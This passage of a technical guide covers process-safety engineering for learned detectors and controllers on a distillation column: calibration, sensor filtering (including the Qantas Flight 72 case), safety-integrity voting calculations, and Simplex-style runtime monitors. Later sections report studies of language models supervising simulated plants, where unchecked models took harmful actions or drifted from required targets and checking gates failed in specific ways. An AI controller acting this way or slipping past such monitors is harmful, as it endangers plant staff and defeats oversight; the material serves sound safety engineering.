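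Keeping calibration data separate from training data is essential because models usually score their own training data too favourably. Blakely acknowledges that he set his thresholds on training data and didn't measure the resulting bias. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their wind-turbine model to an earlier block of normal data and set the threshold on a separate one.

Mudasir and colleagues apply conformal detection to the Tennessee Eastman process in *RBC-AD* (2026). According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), their detector has an explicit false-alarm budget. A simulator suits this method because it can supply any amount of normal data from a plant that never ages.

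Success on the simulator may not carry over to real equipment. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues compared 30 detection methods on the simulator and on real pilot plants, including distillation. Scores were far lower on the real data. Blakely found a similar gap when false alarms were limited to 0.1 percent. Conventional statistical detectors scored perfectly on six of seven simulated disturbances, but detection rates fell unevenly on data from a real sodium test facility, where neural networks did worst.

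### When the guarantee weakens

The column's detector produces 999 scores in 8 hours and 20 minutes. An engineer could collect this minimum in one shift, but all the scores would share the same feed, weather and crew. If a typical disturbance affects 20 scores in a row, the data contain only about 50 separate episodes. The chance that the next episode produces a score above the highest one collected is then about 1 in 50. Samples spread over several months would represent the plant much better.

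The guarantee also fails when the plant changes. *TRACE-C* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold on power-grid data produced 62 alerts, roughly 20 times too many, and attributes about 90 percent of the alerts to seasonal drift.

Engineers can at least use a rising number of exceedances as a warning that the calibration is out of date, as *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* points out. The column should produce about three exceedances a day, so if it produces 20 a day for a week, the plant or its instruments have changed.

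Other researchers adjust the threshold automatically. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from past predictions how much weight to give each earlier score. This can keep the false-alarm rate steady as conditions change, but if a fault develops slowly, the threshold can rise with it and the fault can be missed. An engineer can reduce this risk by setting a limit that the threshold can't exceed without approval.

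### What happened when unfamiliar data silenced alarms

The diagnosis system by Mohammadi and colleagues withholds a test's alarm when its networks disagree too much. They tried this on three systems: a simulated pair of water tanks, the unit that injects urea into a truck's exhaust, and the air intake of a petrol engine. Each system had several tests, and each test was supposed to respond to some faults and ignore others. The table compares the results without and with the suppression of alarms on unfamiliar data:

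| System | Alarms for faults the test should ignore | Missed detections of faults it should catch | False alarms on healthy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 9.1% → 2.2% | 23.0% → 43.8% | 1.2% → 1.2% |
| Truck exhaust | 4.7% → 4.0% | 64.0% → 72.9% | 3.8% → 3.7% |
| Engine air intake | 0.7% → 0.4% | 58.0% → 67.3% | 0.5% → 0.5% |

Suppression cut misleading alarms in the water tanks by three quarters but nearly doubled missed detections. It hardly changed false alarms on healthy data, which matter most for false shutdowns. With suppression on, replacing fixed limits with ones that widen with noise reduced these false alarms from 4.2 to 1.2 percent for the tanks, from 11.8 to 3.7 percent for the truck and from 2.3 to 0.5 percent for the engine. The experiment doesn't show how well suppression would work during a healthy product change, when it should be most useful.

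Mohammadi and colleagues warn that suppression can hide real faults, because a fault can also push readings outside the training data. They report better diagnosis overall in all three systems, and explain that harmless anomalies outnumbered the hidden faults. But their overall error score counts wrong diagnoses only when the system has detected a problem. A system that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score, so the improvement doesn't show that suppression was worth the extra missed faults.

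The column is at risk of overfilling about once in ten years, so an overfill will almost certainly be unfamiliar to a detector trained on normal operation. If unfamiliar readings only silence the detector, it will give no warning when the column overfills.

### An action for every result

Unfamiliar data therefore needs its own outcome with a defined response. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) sorts samples into normal, faulty and ambiguous, with the last category for samples that fit no known label. A plant also has to decide who does what when that result appears. For the column, the rules could be:

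| Result | What the model may do | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter fails a check | Continue with the other two | Inspect the transmitter during the shift |
| Two or three fail | Nothing; the operator takes over the valves | Cut the feed until someone confirms the level |
| The mass balance fails | Continue, but not dismiss any alarm | Look for a leak or an overfill, and cut the feed after five minutes without an explanation |
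| All checks pass, but the data are unfamiliar | Show "no valid score" and give no all-clear | Look for a known cause, such as a product change, and cut the feed after ten minutes without one |

The ordinary alarms and trips stay active during the wait. At the fastest possible rise, a level of 50 percent reaches 70 percent in ten minutes, which is still below the high-level alarm. If the level starts at 70 percent, ten minutes is too long, so the rule should shorten the wait as the level rises.

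The software also has to give the model a value while a reading is missing. Repeating the last good value for one minute hides a rise of at most 2 points. An aviation accident shows that what the software does at the end of that minute is just as important.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet after a sensor filter accepted a false reading, throwing people against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously.

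*In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the logic of an aircraft's data filter down to fractions of a second. Like the column, the aircraft had three redundant measurements and a computer that acted on them. Its software was conventional, so every step can be followed.

The measurement was the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing loses lift, and the flight computers push the nose down to prevent this. Three units supplied the angle, and the computers read them 25 times a second. The filter followed four rules:

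1. In normal operation, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast the result can change.
2. If either differs too much from the middle of the three readings, keep using the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a unit stays wrong for more than one second, ignore it for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting its change.

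These rules handled a single spike, a lasting jump and a steady drift. But unit 1 had begun to send repeated spikes, marked as valid data. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with this sequence:

| Time after first spike | Unit 1 | What the filter did | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Jumps to a false value | Started to hold the last good result | 2.3° |
| Under 1 second | Returns to normal | Kept unit 1, because the spike was short | 2.3° |
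| 1.2 seconds | Shows 50.6° in a second spike | Took the new average without a check | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Returns to normal | Limited how fast the result could fall | Gradually falling from 26° |

The false value of 26 degrees was the average of 50.6 and the correct 2.3 degrees. The limit on sudden changes, which normally protects against spikes, then slowed the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, milder dive. A different computer was in charge by then, but it used the same filter.

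The middle of the three readings would have stayed correct, and the A330 used the middle value for most other measurements. Airbus treated this one differently because units 2 and 3 had their sensors close together on the right side of the aircraft, so both could be wrong in the same way and outvote unit 1. This happened on a test flight in December 1991, and Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in the redesign that followed. The hold could not last longer because the aircraft needs a current angle during fast manoeuvres.

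Airbus's safety assessment of the new filter considered spikes from one unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. The company knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so routine operation was unlikely to reveal the problem. Airbus later redesigned the filter so that bad data from a single unit can't affect it, according to ATSB (2011).

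A filter on the column that holds a level for one minute and then accepts the next reading would have the same weakness. The engineer can fix it by comparing that reading with those from the other two transmitters before using it, and by counting short spikes and removing the transmitter from the model's inputs if they repeat. Since the software takes a reading every 30 seconds, a test can cover every spacing between two spikes from 30 seconds to several minutes. The engineer should then repeat the whole series while the true level is rising, to check that the corrected filter doesn't reject a real overfill.

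## Keeping protection independent of the model

Careful thresholds and data checks make a model's mistakes rarer but do not eliminate them, so a plant needs protection that still works when the model is wrong. Process engineers already assume that ordinary controllers and operators will sometimes fail, and they add equipment that does not depend on either.

### Layers of protection

Engineers call each safeguard a *layer of protection*. On the example column, the ordinary controller holds the level near 50 percent, the operator responds to the alarm at 75, and the safety system closes the feed valve at 90. Relief valves that lead to a closed tank could add another layer.

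When layers fail independently, engineers multiply their failure probabilities. As calculated earlier, a safety system that fails on one demand in 100 leaves one column overfill unanswered every 1,000 years. The company tolerates only one every 10,000 years, so it needs to reduce that rate another tenfold.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) grades protective functions in two standards. IEC 61508 covers safety equipment in all industries, and IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants. For functions that face a demand less than once a year, the four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) are:

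| Level | Fails on | Divides the hazard rate by |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a safety integrity level, the standards require redundancy and a disciplined development process as well as a calculated failure probability, because the calculation covers parts that break but not specification or software errors. The calculation also leaves out a learned model's typical errors, which come from its training data and design.

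The risk reductions from a detector and a safety system can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If they do, a detector that recognises nine overfills in ten would supply the missing factor of ten, which is also the most a company may claim under IEC 61511 for a layer in its ordinary control system.

### Why the safety system is separate

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, recommend the average probability of failure on demand as a measure for safety systems that work independently of the control system. Under IEC 61511, engineers normally keep the safety and control systems separate. According to the 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), separation limits the damage a control-system failure can do to the safety system and makes the safety system easier to validate, manage and protect from intruders. It also leaves engineers free to change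 the control system, which they change far more often than the safety system. This is particularly useful with a learned model, because a team that retrains the model every month would otherwise have to revalidate the trip every month.

Separation has to cover the sensors, valves, logic and wiring. The 61508 Association, an industry group, says suppliers have moved away from complete physical separation. Many plants now have separate control and safety computers on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both. Even if the hardware is safety-certified, the same people may program and maintain both systems. If the team that updates the learned model can also change the trip's settings from that workstation, one mistake could affect both the model and the trip.

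The column's controller and safety system are not fully separate, because they share three transmitters. A detector that reads only these transmitters adds no independent evidence about the level, because it calculates its score from their readings. It may use the readings better than a fixed limit does, for example by detecting that all three have frozen. But it cannot detect a wrong density setting, because three readings of 80 percent look the same whether the true level is 80 or 90 percent.

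### How voting affects missed hazards

The number of transmitters needed to trigger a trip determines how well the column tolerates a failed one. Suppose each transmitter develops a dangerous, undetected failure at a rate λ of one per million hours, or about once in 114 years. For example, it might stick at 50 percent without anyone noticing until the yearly test.

At *t* hours after a test, the chance that a transmitter has failed is about λt. It rises from zero to λT over the test interval T, which is 8,760 hours, so it averages half of λT. For two transmitters, the chance that both have failed is (λt)², which averages (λT)² ÷ 3. Multiplying the two yearly averages would give (λT)² ÷ 4, which is too low because both transmitters are most likely to have failed at the end of the year. The formulas, which Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, writes in an equivalent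 form, are:

- **One out of one** (a single transmitter): λT ÷ 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³
- **One out of two** (either can trip): (λT)² ÷ 3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵
- **Two out of two** (both must agree): λT = 8.8 × 10⁻³
- **Two out of three** (any two can trip): (λT)² = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵

The last formula comes from the three possible pairs of failed transmitters, each with a probability of (λT)² ÷ 3. The full IEC 61508 formulas, set out in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), also include repair time and failures that the equipment detects itself.

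These figures assume that transmitters fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several at once, such as a blocked pipe that all three share or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. If 10 percent of failures have a common cause, the result for two out of three becomes:

(0.9 × λT)² + 0.1 × λT ÷ 2 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁴

That is more than six times the earlier figure. Common causes now account for almost 90% of it, so adding a fourth transmitter of the same type would hardly help.

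The 10 percent is an assumed round number. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, derive such shares from operating experience, which is a better basis. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, adds a factor that depends on the voting arrangement. If that factor were two for the column, the failure probability would rise to about 9.4 × 10⁻⁴.

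Three identical copies of a learned detector that read the same data will make the same mistakes, so voting among them protects only against a broken computer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about duplicated components in autonomous machines and recommends using different algorithms or sensing methods to reduce shared failures.

### How voting affects false trips

A transmitter can also fail in the safe direction, for example by jumping to 100 percent and voting for a trip. Suppose this happens at a rate *s* of two in a million hours and a repair takes R = 24 hours. The rates of false trips are then:

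- **One out of one:** s
- **One out of two:** 2s
- **Two out of two:** 2s²R
- **Two out of three:** 6s²R

With two-out-of-three voting, the first failure can occur in any of the three transmitters. A false trip follows only if one of the other two also fails before the first is repaired, so the false-trip rate is 3s × 2s × R.

| Votes needed | Missed demands, independent failures | Missed demands, 10% common cause | False trips, independent failures | False trips, 10% common cause |
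|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 | One in 57 years | One in 57 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,200 | One in 29 years | One in 30 years |
| Two out of two | 1 in 110 | 1 in 120 | One in 590,000 years | One in 570 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | One in 200,000 years | One in 570 years |

One out of two misses the fewest hazards but has the most false trips. Two out of two has very few false trips but misses about twice as many hazards as a single transmitter. Two out of three keeps both low. When common-cause failures are included, it misses about as many hazards as one out of two, so the main benefit of the third transmitter is fewer false trips.

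The very long intervals between false trips depend on quick repairs. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an engineering textbook, explains that the formulas assume staff learn of every safe failure, for instance through an alarm when transmitters disagree. If a transmitter stuck at 100 percent went unnoticed until the yearly test, separate failures would cause a false trip under two-out-of-three voting about once every 1,100 years instead of once every 200,000.

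### Adding the logic and the valve

The transmitters are only one part of the safety system. Its computer and the feed valve must also work, so engineers add their failure probabilities. Suppose the computer fails on one demand in 10,000. The valve has twice a transmitter's rate of dangerous failures, which gives 8.8 × 10⁻³ with a yearly test:

| Part | Probability of failure on demand | False trips |
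|---|---|---|
| Three transmitters, two out of three | 0.0005 | One in 570 years |
| Safety computer | 0.0001 | One in 230 years |
| Feed valve | 0.0088 | One in 23 years |
| Whole safety system | 0.0094 | One in 20 years |

The total is close to the one failure in 100 demands assumed earlier. The valve causes more than 90% of it, so better voting or a better detector can improve the system only slightly.

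The company can now check whether the detector supplies the missing factor of ten. Assume that it recognises nine overfills in ten when its inputs are correct, and none when the shared transmitters fail:

| What the detector reads | What it operates | Unanswered overfills |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | One in 1,070 years |
| The same three transmitters | The same feed valve | One in 1,080 years |
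| Its own level gauge | The same feed valve | One in 1,130 years |
| The same three transmitters | The feed pump | One in 7,200 years |
| Its own level gauge | The feed pump | One in 10,700 years |

Only the last arrangement meets the company's target. The earlier estimate that a detector with authority to trip would cut unanswered overfills tenfold therefore does not hold if the detector has to close the same valve.

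The detector in the last row also needs a separate computer and power supply. A simple level switch that stops the pump could serve the same purpose without a model, if someone keeps it working. Nobody did that for the high-level switch at Buncefield. The company might instead install a second feed valve in series. With the same 10 percent common-cause share, the safety system would then fail on about one demand in 640. But either valve could close by mistake, so false trips would occur about every 11 years instead of every 20.

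### Handing control to a fallback controller

A safety system acts only when the plant reaches a limit. If a learned controller is moving the valves, the plant can switch to a simpler control program before then, without shutting down. This may be necessary because standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a controller will keep a plant within its limits, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains.

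Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs the learned controller with a simple, well-understood *fallback controller*, and a *runtime monitor* selects which of the two operates the plant. The fallback controller only has to keep the plant safe, so it can be less efficient than the learned one.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. A neural network normally controls the motor, and a fallback controller takes over when needed. They estimated the *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which the fallback can still recover. Their monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the neural network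 regains control only after the index has dropped to 0.1. This gap works like the deadband on an alarm.

In the test, the researchers pushed the pole. The network's response made the pole less stable, so the monitor switched to the fallback, which rebalanced the pole before the network resumed control. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and could also switch if the network's output was late. In 10,000 samples, the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond limit.

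Nesti and colleagues point out that a monitor should check where the system will be at the next step, since one bad command can push it out of the safe region before the next check. They omitted this prediction because timing was tight and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. They also varied the pendulum's physical parameters by 5 percent, and the fallback did not fail from any point they sampled on the estimated boundary, though they note that sampling cannot rule out a failure.

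On the column, the prediction is easy to include. The level can rise by at most 2 points a minute. Suppose the monitor checks it every 30 seconds, the handover takes another 30 seconds, and the fallback controller needs three minutes to bring the rise smoothly to a halt. In the worst case, the learned controller closes the outlet just after a check:

- before the next check: 0.5 minutes × 2 = 1 point
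- during the handover: 0.5 minutes × 2 = 1 point
- during recovery, at an average of 1 point a minute: 3 points

The monitor has to hand control to the fallback at 85 percent to keep the level from passing the trip limit of 90 percent. This handover point must be calculated from the fastest possible rise, not the current one, because the learned controller could make a sudden move between checks. If the fallback needed ten minutes to recover, the handover would have to happen at 78 percent. A sensible rule might return control to the learned controller only after the level has stayed between 45 and 55 percent for ten minutes.

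A control system should also bring in a person when the protective system takes over. *GURU* (2026), a design for controlling a nuclear reactor, hands the plant to a conventional protective system and alerts the human supervisor when conditions leave the safe region or an action would break a hard limit.

### When the monitor reads a faulty sensor

The handover at 85 percent allows nothing for measurement errors. Two sensor faults have very different effects:

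| Fault | True level at handover | Highest level before the fallback stops the rise | What the trip does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 90% | Stays ready at 90% |
| The monitor reads one transmitter, which is stuck at 50 | No handover | – | Closes the feed at 90%, on the other two votes |
| Liquid density is 620 instead of 700, so all three read low | 96% | 102% | Nothing, because the readings cannot exceed 89% |

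With the stuck transmitter, the column shuts down when a handover would have been enough, but the safety system prevents the overfill. Letting the monitor use the middle of the three readings would avoid the unnecessary shutdown.

The density error causes both the monitor and the trip to fail, and the level passes 100 percent, where damage begins. Handing over at 83 would keep it just below 100 in this case, but not if the density fell to 610. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that when a system cannot measure its full state, a safety filter's guarantee holds only if its design tolerates measurement error. Engineers therefore need to know how large the error can get.

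A better fix is to add a radar gauge, which does not depend on the density setting. The monitor can then act on the higher of the two levels and also compare them. If the controller holds the transmitter reading at 50 percent with the lighter liquid, the radar shows more than 56 percent, so staff could find the error long before an overfill.

The company also has to decide what happens when the two measurements disagree. Until someone confirms the level, the system should fall back on an action that doesn't require knowing it, such as closing the feed.

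Researchers working on robots and vehicles have reached similar conclusions. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a safety filter that shares the planner's corrupted camera images can fail in the same way as the planner. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) extends the search for shared weaknesses to power, processors, communication and timing. For the column, engineers can trace each of these from the instrument to the valve and mark every part that the learned controller, monitor and trip share.

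Some models are designed to limit the damage from bad readings. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned controller for cooling buildings whose forecaster provably limits the influence of any one corrupt reading. That would help with a spike in one transmitter, but not with a wrong density setting, which corrupts every level reading.

### Tests on simulated chemical plants

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models operating above a complete set of conventional protection. The simulated plant has a reactor, a distillation column, eight control loops and 11 automatic interlocks that the language models cannot bypass. The tests covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. The language models could change targets or start spare pumps, and different versions of the system checked their proposals in different ways.

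Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. In the main comparison, it stopped in 7 with each of three models and no check on the proposals beyond whether the plant could carry them out:

| Check before each action | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
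| Fixed rules on evidence and procedures | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The checks made little difference except with Llama, the smallest model. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance. They also warn that a second call to the same language model may repeat the first call's mistakes, a common-cause failure in software.

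In another series, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped 9 times without a check, 11 times with the second call, and 5 times with either the simulation or the fixed rules. In one unchecked run, the model lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained the drum faster. The plant tripped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without any intervention. A check is therefore most useful when a model can act repeatedly.

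The interlocks in this study read the simulator's true values, which no real safety system can do. One of the faults made the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. If the interlock set at 4 bar had used that sensor, it would have acted only at a true pressure of 5.2 bar. The study therefore shows how well language models can avoid trips when the interlocks always receive correct values, but not what happens when the model and the interlocks share a faulty sensor.

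The models also had an advantage because the simulated plant paused while they decided. With the simulation check, an average decision took 118 seconds for GPT-5 nano and 405 seconds for Mistral. In 405 seconds, the level in the example column could rise by 13.5 points.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows how a check can itself cause needless interventions. A language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a rule-based gate simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked the change if the simulation broke any of nine limits.

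At one operating point, the model without a gate replaced the required purity target with whatever purity the column was producing in 6 of 10 runs. The gate reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it allowed the first steps of the drift because each looked safe on its own. It later blocked the model's attempt to return to the correct target and kept the last accepted one, which had already drifted.

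Of the gate's 590 blocks, 534 happened because the upper purity limit was the same as the normal target, 99 percent, so the ordinary controller's tiny overshoots counted as violations. At another operating point, the gate rejected the correct target at the start of all 50 runs and ended them. A company that sets a monitor's limit at the normal operating target could stop a healthy plant in the same way.

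In Alhazmi's study of language models supervising the Tennessee Eastman process, the model and its checker used the same simulator, so an error in the simulator would have affected both. With the main model, removing the checker changed none of the 39 outcomes. That model never proposed an action that the simulation check would have blocked, so these runs don't show whether the check would catch a dangerous one.

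Alhazmi also tried a stricter gate in a small pilot with four scenarios. With it, the language model could run the plant without handing over to an operator 41 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. A cautious monitor can therefore shift much of the work back to people, and the company has to plan for enough operators.

### When stopping is not safe

For the example column, closing the feed is a safe response to a high level. Other equipment keeps a hazard under control only while it runs. Suppose an invented reactor contains 10 tonnes of liquid and a reaction that releases 1,000 kilowatts of heat. Warming the liquid by one degree takes about 25,000 kilojoules. If a false trip stops the cooling pump, the temperature rises by:

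1,000 × 60 ÷ 25,000 = 2.4 degrees a minute

If a dangerous side reaction starts 30 degrees above the normal temperature, the plant has at most 12.5 minutes, and probably less because most reactions speed up as they warm. The safe response is to stop the feed and keep the cooling running, because the material already inside continues to react. Engineers therefore choose springs that close the feed valve and open the cooling valve when the air supply fails.

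This also affects the choice of voting. A trip that stops the cooling pump when it vibrates protects the pump but endangers the reactor. If the vibration sensors failed at the rates used above, one-out-of-two voting would stop the pump by mistake about once in 30 years, and two-out-of-three voting about once in 570. Because a false trip is itself a hazard here, there is a strong reason to add the third sensor or have a spare pump start automatically.

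In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the reaction absorbs heat. At the first high-pressure limit, the interlock stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed on, because the feed helps take up heat. It cuts the feed to 40 percent only at a higher pressure. An engineer who copied the column's rule and closed the feed first would remove some of the cooling.

When a full stop is dangerous or very costly, the plant can run in a reduced state instead. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reactor whose cooling surfaces slowly get dirty. The controller keeps opening the cooling valve until it is fully open, and then the only remedy is to reduce the feed. If dirt left the invented reactor with 700 kilowatts of cooling, running at 65 percent of the normal feed would release about 650 kilowatts of heat, leaving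 about 50 kilowatts of cooling in reserve.

A real power-plant boiler with a leaking valve needed a similar response. *Fault-Tolerant Temperature Control of HRSG Superheaters* (2025) reports that the steam reached nearly 523°C, close to the trip limit, and the operator lowered the temperature target. The unit kept running but produced less power.

Alhazmi recommends *safe parking* when a plant stops behaving as predicted. This older method moves the plant to a stable intermediate state. For the example column, engineers could close the feed and product outlets but keep the steam and condenser running, so the liquid boils, condenses and flows back. This could avoid much of the 12-hour restart after a false alarm, but it would be a poor choice during a real overfill because the excess liquid would stay in the column.

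Stopping a power grid causes a blackout. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) instead proposes a fallback that returns to fixed rules for distributing power and cuts off areas in rotation, exempting clinics and lifts. Operators have to rehearse the plan before they need it.

Reduced operation can create hazards. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a vent gradually lost capacity, and the unchecked language model responded by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure target. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and after the fault ended, a drum ran so low that the plant tripped. Engineers therefore have to test how the plant enters reduced operation, how long it can stay there and how it returns to normal.

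Sometimes no reduced state is available. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost most of its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but they did not test combinations. If engineers find no workable reduced state for their own plant, the fallback should start a controlled shutdown while there is still time to complete it.

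## Testing whether the model tells faults from hazards

Independent protection limits the damage a wrong model can do, but the company still has to find out how often the model is wrong and whether its errors cause false shutdowns or missed hazards. For the example column, engineers have to test the detector on both instrument faults and real overfills and record what it would have done. They normally start with tests that can't disturb the plant and connect the detector to live equipment only at the end.

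### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What the engineer does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Runs past readings through the detector | False alarms in conditions the plant has already met | Missed hazards, if the record contains hardly any hazards |
| Injected faults | Adds stuck values, drift, spikes or delays to a recording | Whether the detector reacts to a fault of known size | How the controller and the liquid would have responded |
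| Simulator | Creates faults and overfills in a simulated column with working control loops | What happens after a bad reading | Anything the simulator's equations leave out |
| Hardware in the loop | Connects the real control computers to the simulated column | Errors in timing, scaling and lost signals | Whether real liquid behaves like the simulated liquid |
| Running without authority | Gives the detector live readings but disconnects it from the valve | False trips under real conditions | Its response to hazards that don't occur during the trial |

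Recorded data contain real noise, maintenance and operating habits, but seldom enough hazards to test a model. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 years of hourly readings from a French nuclear site run by the electricity company EDF. Leaves from two rivers can clog the site's cooling water filters and force a reactor to shut down. This happened 20 times in about 223,000 hours, in only six separate periods. Most of the 29 methods tested found the two obvious clusters of shutdowns, but few found the isolated ones.

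Some of the false alarms in that study coincided with real events. Many methods flagged two dates in July 2012 and July 2013 when staff were shutting down a reactor on schedule. Many also flagged 20 March 2007, when a peak spring tide followed a high river flow, which are ideal conditions for clogging. No automatic shutdown followed, so the alarm counts as false, but Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have stepped in early enough to prevent one. An engineer who runs the column's history through a detector should read the shift log for each alarm before deciding it was false.

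Fault injection supplies some of the missing cases. In *MIDAS*, Markovic, Leon and colleagues (2022) simulated an ice-cream factory 1,000 times and froze, shifted or ramped the readings of level and temperature sensors in 742 of the runs. Because every anomaly in the collection is an altered reading, a model that attributed every anomaly to a sensor fault would always be right, so the data can't test whether it recognises a process upset.

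Where the engineer injects the fault also matters. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) added ten kinds of anomaly to building data, including drift, stuck values and delayed responses, but kept the models' forecasts unchanged. This tests whether the gap between forecast and reading grows, but not what the model does when the bad reading is one of its inputs. According to the paper, its artificial labels don't represent real equipment faults.

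Injecting a fault into a recording also leaves out the control loop's response. If the engineer adds 10 points to all three level readings to imitate a fault in a pipe they share, the altered recording shows 60 percent instead of 50 for as long as the fault lasts, which is easy to detect. In the real column, the controller would drain liquid until the readings returned to 50, and the true level would settle at 40. The fault would then appear to the detector only as a brief disturbance.

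A simulator with working control loops reproduces this behaviour and lets the engineer overfill the column hundreds of times. But simulated data can be too regular. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) points out that data from the Tennessee Eastman process are essentially deterministic, despite some artificial noise.

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the simulated column replaces the transmitters and sends currents of 4 to 20 milliamperes to the plant's actual control and safety computers. The engineer can disconnect a wire to see whether the software fills in a zero, enter a 2-metre range for a transmitter with a 3-metre range, or restart a computer during an overfill. Timing the path from the rising current to the command that closes the feed valve shows how much of the response time the equipment uses. Blakely lists HAI, a public testbed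 of this type, among the main sources of data from deliberate attacks on industrial equipment.

In the last stage, the detector runs on live data from the column for months and logs every trip it would have made. The operators shouldn't see its scores during the trial, because if they act on one, nobody can tell how the event would have ended otherwise. A year-long trial has only about a 10 percent chance of including a real threat of overfilling, so it tests for false shutdowns but hardly at all for missed hazards. EDF has not put any of Parrino and colleagues' 29 methods into operation.

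### Pairs of cases with nearly the same readings

A detector can pass all five stages without being able to tell a fault from a hazard. If every test fault is a jagged spike and every test overfill is a smooth rise, it only has to measure roughness. The engineer should therefore build pairs of cases in which the level readings look nearly the same but the correct responses differ:

| Level readings | Case without an overfill | Case with an overfill | What tells them apart |
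|---|---|---|---|
| All three rise by 5 points in five minutes | The pipe to the vapour side is blocked, and the column's pressure rises by about 1,030 pascals | The outlet is blocked, and liquid builds up | Outlet flow, which rises in the first case and stops in the second |
| One climbs to 95, two stay at 50 | One transmitter has failed | The column is nearly full, and two transmitters are stuck | The flow balance, and whether the two steady signals still contain noise |
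| All three fall from 100 to 89 | Excess liquid is draining away | The level is above the transmitters' range, and heating makes the liquid lighter | The flow balance and the temperature |
| All three stay near 50 while the feed increases | The controller opens the outlet in time | The network keeps repeating old values | Timestamps and the outlet flow |

In the pair with falling readings, the sensors are right in the safe case and wrong in the dangerous one. Each case in the test record therefore needs two labels, one for the cause and one for the correct action.

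The engineer should pass a pair only if the model gets both cases right. A model that always answers "sensor fault" may get half the cases right but will pass no pairs, and random guessing between two answers passes one pair in four. Scoring in pairs would have revealed this failure in the small language models in Klymenko's experiments that diagnosed a sensor fault almost every time.

A few of the fault and hazard pairs should be identical in every signal the model receives. No model can tell these apart, so the correct response is to report that the cause is unknown and leave the trip enabled.

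Real equipment can also supply pairs, but at greater cost. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* describes 119 experiments in a laboratory distillation plant, and most of those with a deliberate anomaly have a matching fault-free run. These pairs test whether a model detects an anomaly, but to test whether it can identify the cause, a laboratory would have to match each process upset with a sensor fault that imitates it.

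### A simulated plant and a sodium loop

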